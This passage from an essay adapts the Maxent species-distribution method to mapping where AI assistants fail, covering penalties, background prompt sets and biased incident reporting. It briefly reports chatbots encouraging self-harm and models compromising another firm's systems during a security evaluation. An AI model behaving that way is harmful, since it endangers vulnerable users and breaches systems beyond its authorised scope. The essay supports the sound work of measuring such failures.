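With 375 failures and *c* set to 1, the penalty lowers the multiplier for long prompts in the four-region example from 4 to 3.5, and the multiplier for other languages from 2 to 1.8. With only 15 failures in the same proportions, it lowers them to 2.3 and 1.2. The penalty makes the map flatter than the truth when records are scarce, so an effect that looks small on the map may be large.

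Without a penalty, the errors can be much worse. With five recorded failures and 1,000 yes-or-no features, each true of half of all prompts and unrelated to failure, about 31 features would be true of all five failures by chance, and about 31 would be true of none. To match these features' averages over the failures exactly, the model would have to assign zero probability to every prompt that differs from the five failures on any of these 62 or so features.

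Phillips and colleagues saw a milder version of this with threshold features. When they set *c* to 0.01, the fitted curves for the yellow-throated vireo had many narrow peaks, each caused by a single record. The model's predictions also depended heavily on which way a slope faced. When they set *c* to 1, the peaks disappeared and the direction of the slope had no effect.

The number of records also determines which features are worth using. In the bird data, models with products began to beat models with only linear and squared terms at about 30 to 40 records. Both were close to their best at 50 to 100 records. Models with threshold features did worse than either on small samples and slightly better from about 400 records. All these models used seven environmental variables, and a model with more would probably need more records.

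Using text embeddings as features would take the method far outside those conditions. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. If each prompt had an embedding of 768 numbers, adding the squares and products would bring the total to 296,064 features, against 215 failures in the original four-region records. The penalty would remove most of these features, but which ones remained would depend heavily on chance. The individual numbers also have no plain meaning, so a developer could not tell from the coefficients what was wrong with the assistant. Starting with a small set of named features is safer. An analyst who needs embeddings could first use them to sort prompts into a few dozen topics, then use the topics as features.

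The penalty does not protect against copied records, because the formula for the tolerance assumes that every record is independent. If a hundred users submit the same attack, the tolerance is a tenth of what it would be for one record, although the hundred reports contain hardly more information than one. An analyst should merge such copies before fitting the model.

When two features are closely correlated, Maxent sometimes gives a nonzero coefficient to only one of them. Phillips and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a flat curve that a species is indifferent to that variable. In AI failure records, for example, long prompts tend to contain more instructions, so a zero coefficient for the number of instructions would not show that it is harmless.

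### The same model in other forms

The previous section described a Poisson model in which the expected density of records is exp(α + β·*x*). Fithian and Hastie prove that its slopes β are identical to Maxent's coefficients *b*. Since the best α makes the expected number of records equal the actual number, *n*, substituting it into the log-likelihood leaves, apart from constants,

Σ *b*·*x* − *n* log Σ exp(*b*·*x*)

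where the first sum runs over the recorded failures and the second over the background points. This is exactly the quantity that Maxent maximises when it has no penalty. Adding the same penalty on the slopes to both models leaves them equivalent. The only difference is that the Poisson model goes on to multiply the distribution by *n*. In the evenly tested example, Maxent gives shares of 1/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 8/15, and multiplying by 375 gives back the 25, 100, 50 and 200 records.

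Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, can produce the same coefficients as Maxent. The analyst labels each recorded failure 1 and each background point 0, and gives every background point a very large weight. These weights keep the fitted values close to 0, where the logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential curve Maxent uses. Fithian and Hastie suggest raising the weight until the largest fitted value is below about 0.001.

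Logistic regression without the weights gives the same answer in large samples if the exponential form is correct. If the form is wrong, the two answers agree only when the background points vastly outnumber the records. Fithian and Hastie show the difference with an invented species made up of two subspecies with opposite preferences, one of which accounts for 95% of the population. With heavy weights, the estimated slope settles at 1.325 however many background points there are. Without weights, and with equal numbers of records and background points, it settles at about 1.04. Failures could easily be mixed in this way, for example if an assistant made up citations on long prompts and misread very short ones, and an analyst counted both as one failure type.

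Because Maxent is equivalent to a Poisson model, fitting it doesn't require special software. Fithian and Hastie give single lines of code that turn standard regression programs, including ones that fit smooth curves or combinations of decision trees, into versions of Maxent. Agreement between a Maxent map and a Poisson map of the same failures is not evidence that either is right, because they are the same model. All of these versions give only relative failure rates.

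The standard errors that such programs print are likely to be too small. They leave out the error from sampling background points and assume that the records are independent and the model is correct. Fithian and Hastie advise treating them with suspicion whichever version an analyst uses.

### Raw, logistic and cloglog outputs

Maxent software can report its results on three scales. The raw output is *p*(*x*), scaled to sum to 1 over the background points. Suppose an analyst fits the evenly tested example with 400 background points, 100 from each region.

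| Region | True failure rate | Raw | Logistic | Cloglog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 0.0007 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| English, long | 4% | 0.0027 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Other language, short | 2% | 0.0013 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Other language, long | 8% | 0.0053 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The raw values are in the right ratio, 1 : 4 : 2 : 8, but their size depends on the number of background points. With 4,000 points instead of 400, each value would be a tenth as large.

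The other two outputs convert the raw value to a number between 0 and 1. The logistic output is *k*·raw / (1 + *k*·raw), and the complementary log-log output, or cloglog, is 1 − exp(−*k*·raw). The software normally sets *k* to exp(H), where H is the entropy of the fitted distribution over the background points. An input with a raw value typical of failures therefore scores 0.5 on the logistic scale and 0.63 on the cloglog scale, whether the assistant fails on one prompt in ten or one in a million.

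These outputs look like probabilities, and a developer could easily read the last row as an 81% failure rate when the true rate is 8%. They also understate the differences between regions. Long prompts in other languages fail 8 times as often as short English ones, but their cloglog score is only 4.3 times as high and their logistic score 3.6 times. All three scales rank the regions in the same order, but the raw output is the right one for relative failure rates.

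The cloglog formula is the Poisson formula for the chance of at least one event, so each score can be read as the chance of at least one failure in a batch of prompts from the region. In this example, the batch is about 21 prompts. Nobody chose that size, and it cannot be worked out from the records. If the assistant failed half as often, the same testing would produce half as many records in the same proportions. With the penalty switched off, the scores would be unchanged, but they would then refer to a batch of about 42 prompts.

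To turn Maxent's raw output into failure rates, an analyst needs the overall failure rate from another source. Guillera Arroita (2014) explains that Maxent estimates the ratio between how common certain conditions are where the species occurs and how common they are in the whole landscape. Multiplying this ratio by the species' overall prevalence gives the probability of presence under those conditions. In the example, long prompts in other languages make up 8/15 of the failures and 1/4 of the prompts, a ratio of 2.13. Multiplying this by the overall failure rate of 3.75% gives a failure rate of 8% for these prompts.

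### How Maxent compares with newer methods

When Phillips and colleagues introduced Maxent in 2004, they compared it with GARP, a widely used program that searches for sets of rules about where a species can live. They adjusted Maxent's maps of the 12 birds so that the total area marked suitable matched GARP's. At the stricter of two common GARP settings, GARP missed 8.8% of the held-back bird locations, and Maxent with squares and products missed 4.9%.

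Many later comparisons use a public benchmark of 226 species in six regions. Modellers fit their methods to presence-only records, then test them against separate surveys that also recorded absences. This test is harder than the one on birds, and the scores are lower.

Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to test DeepMaxent in *Applying the Maximum Entropy Principle to Neural Networks Enhances Multi-Species Distribution Models*. DeepMaxent keeps Maxent's exponential form but replaces the squares, products and hinges with features that a neural network learns from many species at once. Predictions for species with few records can therefore benefit from patterns learned from the others. An AI developer could likewise fit several failure types together, so that features learned from common failures could help predict rare ones.

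The table gives average AUCs from that study, including published results for the older methods. Boosted regression trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The plain classifier is a neural network like DeepMaxent's that learns to separate presences from background points treated as absences. The last column uses a target-group background, which takes its points from all records made by the same observers to approximate where they searched.

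| Method | Standard background | Target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| Neural network, plain classifier | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| DeepMaxent | 0.720 | 0.767 |

With the standard background, DeepMaxent was no better than Maxent. With the target-group background, it scored 0.007 higher than Maxent, but switching to that background alone had improved Maxent by 0.039. Adding more layers did not help much either. Networks with one or two hidden layers scored 0.767, and a network with six scored 0.759.

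Ryckewaert and colleagues also trained the same network with a Poisson formula. In theory, this should give the same answer as DeepMaxent, but it scored only 0.758. They suggest that training in small batches may affect the two formulas differently. The equivalence between Maxent and the Poisson model holds for the best possible fit, which training a neural network may not reach.

*A Niche in the Machine* (Dinnage and Warren, 2026) tested TabPFN on the same 226 species. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial data tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Its average AUC was 0.720 in its standard form and 0.728 when adapted to use equal numbers of presences and background points. The original Maxent program scored 0.724, and MaxNet, a newer version, scored 0.732. After further training (fine-tuning) on species data, TabPFN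 scored 0.762, the highest of any method in the test.

That last comparison overstates TabPFN's advantage. Fine-tuning used the survey results, including absences, for about 141 of the 226 species, and the average of 0.762 includes those species. TabPFN scored 0.763 on 67 species kept out of fine-tuning, which Dinnage and Warren take as proof that its advantage carries over to new species. But they also report that an ordinary random forest scored 0.756 on the held-out species, compared with 0.727 on all 226. The held-out species were evidently easier for the random forest, and TabPFN's lead over it was 0.007 on those species, compared with 0.035 on all 226.

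Even so, fine-tuning could suit AI failures better than it suits wildlife. The AI equivalent of survey data from other species would be complete test logs for other failure types or other models. Many developers already have such logs or could produce them cheaply.

Dinnage and Warren also checked whether the methods predict the size of the differences between sites as well as their order. They regressed the survey results on the log-odds of each model's predictions, so a slope of 1 would mean the predicted differences were correct. MaxNet had an average slope of 0.39, so where it predicted a difference of 1 in log-odds between two sites, the actual difference was about 0.39. A slope below 1 means that a model exaggerates differences, although Dinnage and Warren describe it as a sign that the model understates them. Boosted regression trees did much better, with a slope of 0.92. Fine-tuned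 TabPFN had a slope of 1.11, but this rose to around 2 when the test excluded training points within 10 kilometres of any test site. A failure map from Maxent might likewise put kinds of prompt in roughly the right order but exaggerate the differences between their failure rates.

Scores depended more on the region than on the method. Every method did worst in Canada, where MaxNet scored 0.593 and fine-tuned TabPFN at most 0.663. The Canadian records come from Ontario and cluster heavily in its populous south. In the figures that Ryckewaert and colleagues compiled, switching to a target-group background raised Maxent's Canadian score from 0.587 to 0.716, a larger gain than any new method achieved there with the standard background.

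## What the background points stand for and how to choose them

Maxent maps how the failures differ from the background points, so two analysts with the same failures and different backgrounds will get different maps.

### Background points, pseudo-absences and absences

A background point is an input that nobody has checked for failure. Phillips and colleagues explain that such points show which conditions were available to a species, without implying that the species is absent there. rspatial's *Absence and background points*, a tutorial on mapping species with the programming language R, points out that the background is therefore the same regardless of where the species was found. Likewise, one set of background prompts can be used for several failure types if all the failures came from the same stream of prompts.

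A pseudo-absence is a guess about where the species is missing. Some ecologists draw these points from everywhere except the recorded sites, and others draw them only from places that look unsuitable. The equivalent for an assistant would be a set of easy prompts that the analyst assumes it handles well. If these are all short English prompts, the map will show short English prompts as safe even if they are not. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* (Zbinden, van Tiel and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which such guesses did not consistently beat random points and sometimes amplified biases in the records. The paper also uses "pseudo-absence" and "background point" as synonyms, so readers have to check how each study chose its points.

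An absence is a prompt that somebody ran and the model answered well. rspatial advises anyone with good presence-absence data to use a method that accounts for the absences.

### Contaminated controls

In medical research, controls are people assumed to be healthy, whom researchers compare with patients. If some controls have the disease without anyone knowing, statisticians call the control group contaminated. Background points are contaminated in the same way, because the assistant would fail on some of them. Of 375 prompts drawn evenly from the four regions, it would fail on about 14.

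Suppose an analyst trains a classifier to tell *n* recorded failures from *N* background points, and that the testing was even. Among all the points with features *x*, the number of failures is proportional to *n* times the share of failures that have those features. The number of background points is proportional to *N* times the share of all prompts that have them. By Bayes' rule, the first share is *r*(*x*)/*r̄* times the second, where *r*(*x*) is the failure rate for those features and *r̄* is the average failure rate. The classifier's output, the estimated chance that a point is a recorded failure, is therefore

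1 / (1 + *K*/*r*(*x*)), where *K* = *r̄* · *N*/*n*

Phillips and colleagues prove this formula for species. The output rises whenever the failure rate rises, so it ranks inputs correctly. But it is neither equal nor proportional to the failure rate, and it depends on *N*, which the analyst chose. The table shows the output for the 375 failures in the evenly tested example.

| Region | True failure rate | 375 background points | 3,750 background points | 37,500 background points |
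|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 0.21 | 0.026 | 0.0027 |
| English, long | 4% | 0.52 | 0.096 | 0.011 |
| Other language, short | 2% | 0.35 | 0.051 | 0.0053 |
| Other language, long | 8% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.021 |

The assistant handled 9,625 prompts correctly in this example. With that many background points, the outputs would be 1.0%, 4.0%, 2.0% and 7.7%, which are nearly right. But someone with only the failures doesn't know how many prompts the assistant handled correctly.

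Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson point process models solve the "pseudo-absence problem" for presence-only data*, show the same effect in real records of an Australian tree, *Angophora costata*. When they reduced the spacing of the background grid from 2 kilometres to 500 metres, which gave 16 times as many points, the classifier's probabilities changed by a factor of 16. The Poisson model gave the same map with either grid, and the best areas had 0.05 to 0.2 expected records per square kilometre.

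We can still recover the relative failure rates from a classifier's odds, which are its output divided by one minus its output. By the formula, the odds equal *r*(*x*)/*K*. In the first column of outputs, the odds are 2.13 for long prompts in other languages and 0.27 for short English ones, a ratio of 8, the same as the ratio of the true failure rates.

The background should include the prompts on which the assistant fails. If they were removed, the odds would compare failures with successes, and the ratio would be 8.6 instead of 8. The difference is small because failures are rare. If one kind of prompt failed 80% of the time and another 40%, removing the failures would give a ratio of 6 instead of the correct 2.

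### Prompts have no natural area

A species may have few records in hot, dry valleys because it avoids them or because the region has few such valleys. Fithian and Hastie account for both by writing the expected number of records at a given combination of features as the intensity there times the area of land with those features. The ecologist can measure that area in square kilometres, a unit that does not depend on the species or the features chosen.

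Prompts have no natural unit of area like the square kilometre, and a developer would learn almost nothing about an assistant from background points spread evenly over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each extra word multiplies the number of possible texts by 10,000, so 99.99% of all texts of up to 100 words are exactly 100 words long, and nearly all of those are nonsense.

Failure records alone don't include a denominator for a failure rate, so the background has to supply one. Maxent compares each kind of prompt's share of the failures with its share of the background. A background sampled from real use therefore gives failures per use, while one with the same number of prompts for every kind of task gives failures per kind of task.

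The background also determines what the map looks like when there are few records, because Maxent's penalty then pulls the coefficients towards zero. When all the coefficients are zero, the estimated failures have the same distribution as the background. Using a sample of real use therefore means starting from the assumption that every use is equally likely to fail, while using an even grid means starting from the assumption that every kind of task has the same number of failures.

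### Failure rate and number of failures

Suppose that, in everyday use, 50% of prompts to the four-region assistant are short and in English, 30% are long and in English, 15% are short and in another language, and 5% are long and in another language.

| Region | Failure rate | Share of use | Failures per 10,000 uses | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 1% | 50% | 50 | 20.8% |
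| English, long | 4% | 30% | 120 | 50.0% |
| Other language, short | 2% | 15% | 30 | 12.5% |
| Other language, long | 8% | 5% | 40 | 16.7% |

Long prompts in languages other than English have the highest failure rate but account for only 17% of failures. Half of all failures are on long English prompts, which fail half as often but are six times as common. Halving the failure rate on long English prompts would prevent 60 failures per 10,000 uses, while eliminating every failure on long prompts in other languages would prevent 40.

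That doesn't settle which to fix first. Someone who writes long prompts in another language meets a failure about once in every 12 or 13 prompts, and a map of the number of failures doesn't show this. The number of failures also changes with use. If long prompts in other languages grew from 5% to 20% of use, replacing short English ones, they would account for 46% of all failures even if the assistant stayed the same. A map of failure rates would still be correct, and multiplying those rates by the new shares of use would give the new numbers of failures.

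### Three possible backgrounds

An analyst could sample background prompts from real use, spread them evenly across a list of task types, or have a language model write varied prompts. No known study compares these backgrounds for AI failures.

Suppose users report every failure, so the analyst has all 240 failures from 10,000 uses. The even grid puts a quarter of the background in each region. The prompt-writing model tends to write long prompts, so it puts 40% of the background in each of the two long-prompt regions (English and other languages) and 10% in each of the two short-prompt regions. Each row below gives the relative failure rates that the analyst would read from the map.

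| Background | English, short | English, long | Other, short | Other, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Even grid | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Machine-generated | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Only the sample of real use gives the true relative rates. The even grid gives the relative numbers of failures, 50 : 120 : 30 : 40, which are useful if the analyst knows they are not rates. The machine-generated prompts make the riskiest region look the safest, because the model wrote so many prompts in that region.

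A background drawn from real use works here because the failures also came from real use. If they had come from testers who tried every region equally, the even grid would give the right answer, and a background of real use would make long prompts in other languages look 80 times as risky as short English ones. The background has to match all the prompts people were sending when they found the failures. Ecologists use the same principle to correct for uneven searching.

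Companies hold the logs of real use, so outsiders have to sample from public conversations, and the people who share those may not use the assistant as others do. A sample of real use also covers rare prompts poorly. A kind of prompt that makes up one use in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000. If such a prompt then appears among the failures, there are no similar background points to compare it with.

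An even grid covers rare tasks well, but its result depends on how someone divided up the list of tasks. Suppose the list splits short English prompts into three topics and leaves the other regions whole. Short English prompts then make up half of the background, and the same 240 failures give relative rates of 1 : 7.2 : 1.8 : 2.4. Long English prompts now look 7.2 times as risky as short ones, up from 2.4, because the categories were drawn differently. Ecologists have a mild form of this problem with maps drawn in degrees of latitude and longitude, where cells near the poles cover less land. The software that rspatial describes corrects for this by choosing cells in proportion to their area, but the tasks in a list have no area to correct by.

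Machine-generated prompts are easy to produce in any number, even for a rare task. But they may differ from real prompts in ways unrelated to failure. If users make typing errors and the generator doesn't, typing errors will be more common among the failures than in the background, and the map will show them as a cause of failure even if the assistant handles them perfectly.

### How many points

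Ecologists disagree about how many background points to use, partly because they use different models. In Maxent and the Poisson model, the points approximate a sum over the whole region, so adding more can only improve the approximation. Warton and Shepherd therefore recommend adding points until the fit stops changing. For 721 records of their tree, they settled on a grid of 86,227 points, one per square kilometre of the region. Quadrupling the number of points then changed the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by less than one.

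They also tried 1,000 random points, at the low end of what ecologists commonly used. No coefficient was correct beyond its first significant figure, and the standard errors were 30% to 80% larger. The coefficient for minimum temperature, for example, was −9.9 instead of −16.3. Drawing a map takes fewer points than estimating coefficients, since a grid with a quarter as many points as the final one gave a map that looked identical.

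Phillips and colleagues used 10,000 points, citing earlier work in which larger numbers did not improve Maxent's performance. That number became a default. In *Improving species distribution models by optimising background points*, Rausell-Moreno, Galiana and colleagues (2025) object that many researchers adopt it without giving a reason. They simulated 280 species with known habitats and fitted models with different numbers of points. In areas suitable for a species, the models ranked sites best with about one background point per record, or with points covering about 5% of the study area. The number made little difference in unsuitable areas.

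These results are compatible with Warton and Shepherd's because Rausell-Moreno and colleagues averaged three methods other than Maxent, including a random forest, all of which treat background points as absences. In these methods, a large background can outweigh the records. Zbinden and colleagues similarly conclude from earlier work that Maxent generally benefits from more background points up to a plateau, while a random forest should have a large pool of points but use a balanced number of presences and background points in each tree.

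The number of background points a Maxent failure map needs depends on the kind of prompt that has the fewest of them. In a background of 1,000 prompts from real use, about 50 would be long and in another language. With 40 failures in that region, the standard error of its estimate would be about 34% larger than with an unlimited background. With 10,000 background prompts, it would be only 4% larger, and almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from the small number of failures. As a rough rule, having ten times as many background points as failures in every region that matters keeps the increase to about 5%.

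### How far the background should reach

Ecologists also have to decide how large a region to draw the points from. *Selecting pseudo-absence data for presence-only distribution modeling* (VanDerWal, Shoo and colleagues, 2009) varied the region's size for 12 species from the wet tropics of Australia, using Maxent. The models did best when the points came from within an intermediate distance of the records. As the region grew, the models became simpler, until two variables dominated them.

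The same would probably happen with prompts. If the background included many one-word greetings, length alone would separate most failures from most background points, and the model would rely less on subtler features. A background can also be too narrow. If an analyst made one by rewording the failed prompts, it would have the same mix of lengths and languages as the failures, and the map would show no differences between the regions.

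A wide background makes a map look more accurate than it is. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, give the example of a species present at 10 sites and absent from 90. A model predicts it at 20 sites, including all 10 where it lives. That is twice as many sites as it should predict, yet the model correctly rules out 80 of the 90 absences, or 89%. Adding 900 distant sites that the model also correctly rules out would raise that figure to 99%, although the model would still predict the species at the same 20 sites.

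A failure map with exactly the right rates for the four regions has an AUC of 0.69 when tested on failures and background prompts from real use. If the analyst adds greetings on which the assistant never fails, until they make up half of the background, the AUC rises to 0.84, even though the map of the four regions hasn't changed. Greetings belong in the background if people really send them, but AUCs from backgrounds with different shares of greetings are not comparable.

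Whitford, Shipley and McGuire (2024), in *The influence of the number and distribution of background points*, fitted Maxent in 125 ways for each of 20 North American vertebrates, varying the number of points, the size of a zone around the records, and the share of points inside that zone. The share affected the results more than the number of points did. The Boyce index, which measures whether records become more frequent as predicted suitability rises, was highest for 14 of the 20 species when between a quarter and three quarters of the points were inside the zone.

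Scattering the points over the whole continent worked best by another measure, how much of each species' expert-drawn range the maps covered, but those maps also marked a great deal of land outside the range. When Whitford and colleagues let the boundary of the study area vary with the zone, the share of points inside the zone no longer had a clear effect on the Boyce index. Their results therefore do not support a fixed rule, such as placing half of the background prompts close to known failures. Such a mixture would also make the map's unit hard to interpret, since the map would show neither failures per use nor failures per task.

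### Rules for a prompt set

An analyst should first write down which prompts count as possible inputs and whether one unit is a prompt, a conversation or a user. For a customer-service assistant, the possible inputs might be every message that customers sent during the months when the failures occurred, because messages from other months could come from a different mix of customers.

Every filter has to apply equally to failures and background. If the analyst drops background prompts of more than 4,000 words to save money but keeps failures of that length, very long prompts will seem to always fail. The same rule applies to merging copies of a prompt. Suppose 1,000 students paste in the same essay question and the assistant fails 40 of them. Merging the 40 reports into one while leaving 1,000 copies in the background would make that question look 40 times safer than it is. If the analyst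 merges copies in both, the map shows failures per distinct prompt instead of failures per use.

To cover rare prompts without changing the unit, the analyst can oversample them and apply weights. Warton and Shepherd weight each background point by the area of land it represents, and for prompts the equivalent of area is the share of use. Out of 1,000 background prompts, the analyst could take 250 from each region and weight them 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, in the order of the table. The weighted totals are then 500, 300, 150 and 50, as in real use, and the map still shows 1 : 4 : 2 : 8. But the estimate for long prompts in other languages uses 250 background prompts instead of 50. The analyst has to give the weights to the fitting program, because without them the result is the same as with the even grid.

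Weights also make machine-generated prompts more useful. If a company published only each region's share of use, an outsider could generate prompts for each region and weight them to match. This would correct the balance between regions but not differences within them, such as the missing typing errors. To check for these differences, the outsider could train a classifier to tell the generated prompts from whatever real ones are available, then leave out of the map any features the classifier relies on heavily.

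Before trusting the map, the analyst should draw a second background of the same size by the same method and fit the model again. If the relative failure rates change noticeably, the background is too small. When comparing two versions of an assistant, the analyst should use the same background for both if they received the same mix of prompts. If the mix changed, each version needs a background from its own period, because otherwise a change in what people ask would look like a change in how often the assistant fails.

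The map should come with a description of its background, because readers cannot tell from the colours or scores what "per unit" means. Rausell-Moreno and colleagues cite a review in which nearly half of recent ecology studies did not report how they sampled their background points.

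## How uneven testing and reporting distort the map

A well-chosen background gives the right map only if the recorded failures are a fair sample of all failures, and they rarely are. For a failure to be recorded, someone has to try the input, notice that the output is wrong, recognise the AI as the cause and report the failure, and the report then has to be added to a database. Each of these steps is more likely for some kinds of input than for others.

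### From failure to record

The more people use a system, the more of its failures they find, even if it is getting better. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows this with conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. By these estimates, the failure rate fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone looking only at the entries could not tell that the rate might be falling. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. Those figures describe responses to challenging conversations, so both rates are probably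 too high.

Many failures go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly found similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed, at other firms. They add that developers have trouble observing incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

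Even someone who notices the harm may not connect it with AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Rejected applicants see only a refusal. None of them can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

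Companies know the most about their own failures but rarely publicise them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. These filings need only cover what matters to investors, so companies may have disclosed other incidents elsewhere. New York's recent RAISE Act regulates developers of the most advanced models, but Matias and Zhang argue that it gives some of these developers a reason to avoid reporting.

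Most public records come from outsiders, who favour sudden, alarming failures because these are easy to report. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, all made public by third parties such as journalists, litigants or regulators. They expect harms such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot to be undercounted, because these rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

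Public attention also changes over time. After a widely covered lawsuit, for example, journalists may look for and find similar cases, even though the systems are no worse than before. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate such surges in reports from real changes in risk. It also corrects for reports that arrive days or months after the event. Without that correction, a map comparing versions of an assistant would make the newest look too safe, because many of its failures would not be in the database yet.

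A few people and websites determine much of what databases contain. By spring 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read. Kumar and colleagues found a similar concentration in their registry of agent failures. Ten websites supplied 170 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. One of them, an independent research site, supplied 75, none of which involved actual harm. Actual harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, but the share rises to 31% without that site and 40% without all ten.

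Language also affects which failures get recorded. Kumar and colleagues searched in English, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A database's inclusion rules can also leave regions of the map empty. The agent registry excludes audits of biased output, so an analyst who mapped its records would find no failures of that kind, however common they were.

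The biases at these steps multiply. Suppose a failure in English has an 80% chance of getting through each of six steps, and a failure in another language has a 60% chance. About 26% of the English failures would reach the database, but only about 5% of the others, a ratio of more than five to one.

### Missed failures, false records and copies

The expected number of records from one kind of prompt is

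*n* · [*r* · *d* + (1 − *r*) · *f*] · *c*

Here *n* is the number of prompts tried and *r* is the failure rate. The chance that someone notices and reports a failure is *d*, and the chance that someone records a good answer as a failure is *f*. Each reported case produces *c* records on average. An analyst wants to know *r*, but any of the other four can differ between kinds of prompt and distort the map.

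The table shows what happens in the four-region example when testing is even, at 2,500 prompts per region, but something else goes wrong. The multipliers are those Maxent would fit with an even background and no penalty.

| What goes wrong | Multiplier for another language | Multiplier for long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Reviewers miss half of the failures in every region | 2 | 4 |
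| Reviewers catch 90% of failures in English but 30% in other languages | 0.67 | 4 |
| Reviewers record 2% of good answers as failures | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| One failure on a short English prompt produces 100 extra records | 1.11 | 1.71 |

Like uneven searching for koalas, uneven detection distorts the estimated effect of a feature only if detection depends on that feature or on something correlated with it. In *Nondetection sampling bias in marked presence-only data*, Hefley, Tyre and colleagues (2013) developed a correction for chance sightings of whooping cranes. They warn that an analyst usually cannot tell whether such a dependence exists, and consider it safer to assume that it does.

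They also point out that people may report large flocks more often than small ones. In that case, the average recorded flock is larger than the actual average. Severe AI failures are probably easier to notice than mild ones, so a map that coloured each region by the severity of its recorded failures would tend to exaggerate how severe the failures there are.

An analyst cannot distinguish uneven detection from uneven testing on a map made from failures alone. A complete test log lets the analyst correct for uneven testing by dividing failures by prompts tried, but uneven detection still distorts the result because the log records missed failures as successes. If reviewers catch only 30% of failures in other languages, the log shows a failure rate of 2.4% for long prompts in those languages instead of the true 8%.

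False records distort the map most where failures are rarest. Many developers use a second language model as a judge to grade an assistant's answers. Suppose the judge flags every failure but also flags 2% of good answers. Among 2,500 short English prompts, there are 25 real failures and about 50 false ones, so two thirds of the records are wrong. Among long prompts in other languages, there are 200 real failures and 46 false ones. If the judge errs equally often everywhere, false records are most numerous where testers tried the most prompts, so the map partly reflects testing effort. If the judge errs more often in some languages, those languages will look riskier than they are. Even if the assistant never failed, the judge would produce enough false records to fit a map, which would show only the judge's mistakes.

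Incident databases contain false records for other reasons. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases include allegations as well as established facts. An incident may also be real but not caused by the AI. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Between 27% and 42% of the incidents in which an agent acted involved actual harm, depending on how they classified the doubtful cases.

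A record can also be labeled with the wrong failure type, which adds a point to one map and removes it from another. When two people independently classified a sample of the incidents involving children, their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure types as provisional.

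Duplicate entries make one failure look like many. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in a moving four-day window, so an event that stays in the news longer can turn into several entries. A search of the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent increase of nearly tenfold. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, which left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

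Combining databases adds more duplicate records. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on several databases without removing the overlap, so one incident can count more than once. But merging similar reports can erase real incidents, since the reports may describe different events. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database has a separate category, called a variant, for an event whose causes, harms and system resemble those of an earlier incident. A variant is a new failure, so it belongs on the map. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to group their records and told it to keep records separate when unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule is sensible for an archive, but some duplicates will remain.

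Duplicate prompts are harder to judge. If 100 users run into the same failure during their work, all 100 reports belong on a map of failures per use, but if they tried it after reading about it online, the extra 99 reports reflect only how well known it had become. A company might be able to tell these cases apart by checking whether the reports began before or after the failure became public.

### An invented species in Ontario

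Uneven searching biases a model when the places people search differ from the rest of the region. Phillips and colleagues describe a region where the roads follow ridges and the towns stand on fertile soil. A model fitted to sightings of a species from roadsides and towns would make the species appear to prefer ridges and fertile soil, even if it lives everywhere.

To measure the distortion, they invented a species so that they would know where it lived. They used real maps of environmental conditions in Ontario, Canada, and gave the species a broad preference for average conditions. Its probability of presence was 1 wherever every variable was in the middle 40% of its range. Each variable outside that band multiplied the probability by a factor that fell from 1 at the edge of the band to 0.7 at the ends of the variable's range.

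Phillips and colleagues then simulated surveyors who favoured the south, where most people in Ontario live. The surveyors visited sites in the southern quarter of the province *b* times as densely as in the northern half, with a gradual change in between. They varied *b* from 1, which is even sampling, to 100, where the northern half received only about 1% of the visits. At each visit, the species was present or absent according to its true probability at that site, and visits continued until the surveyors had found it 200 times.

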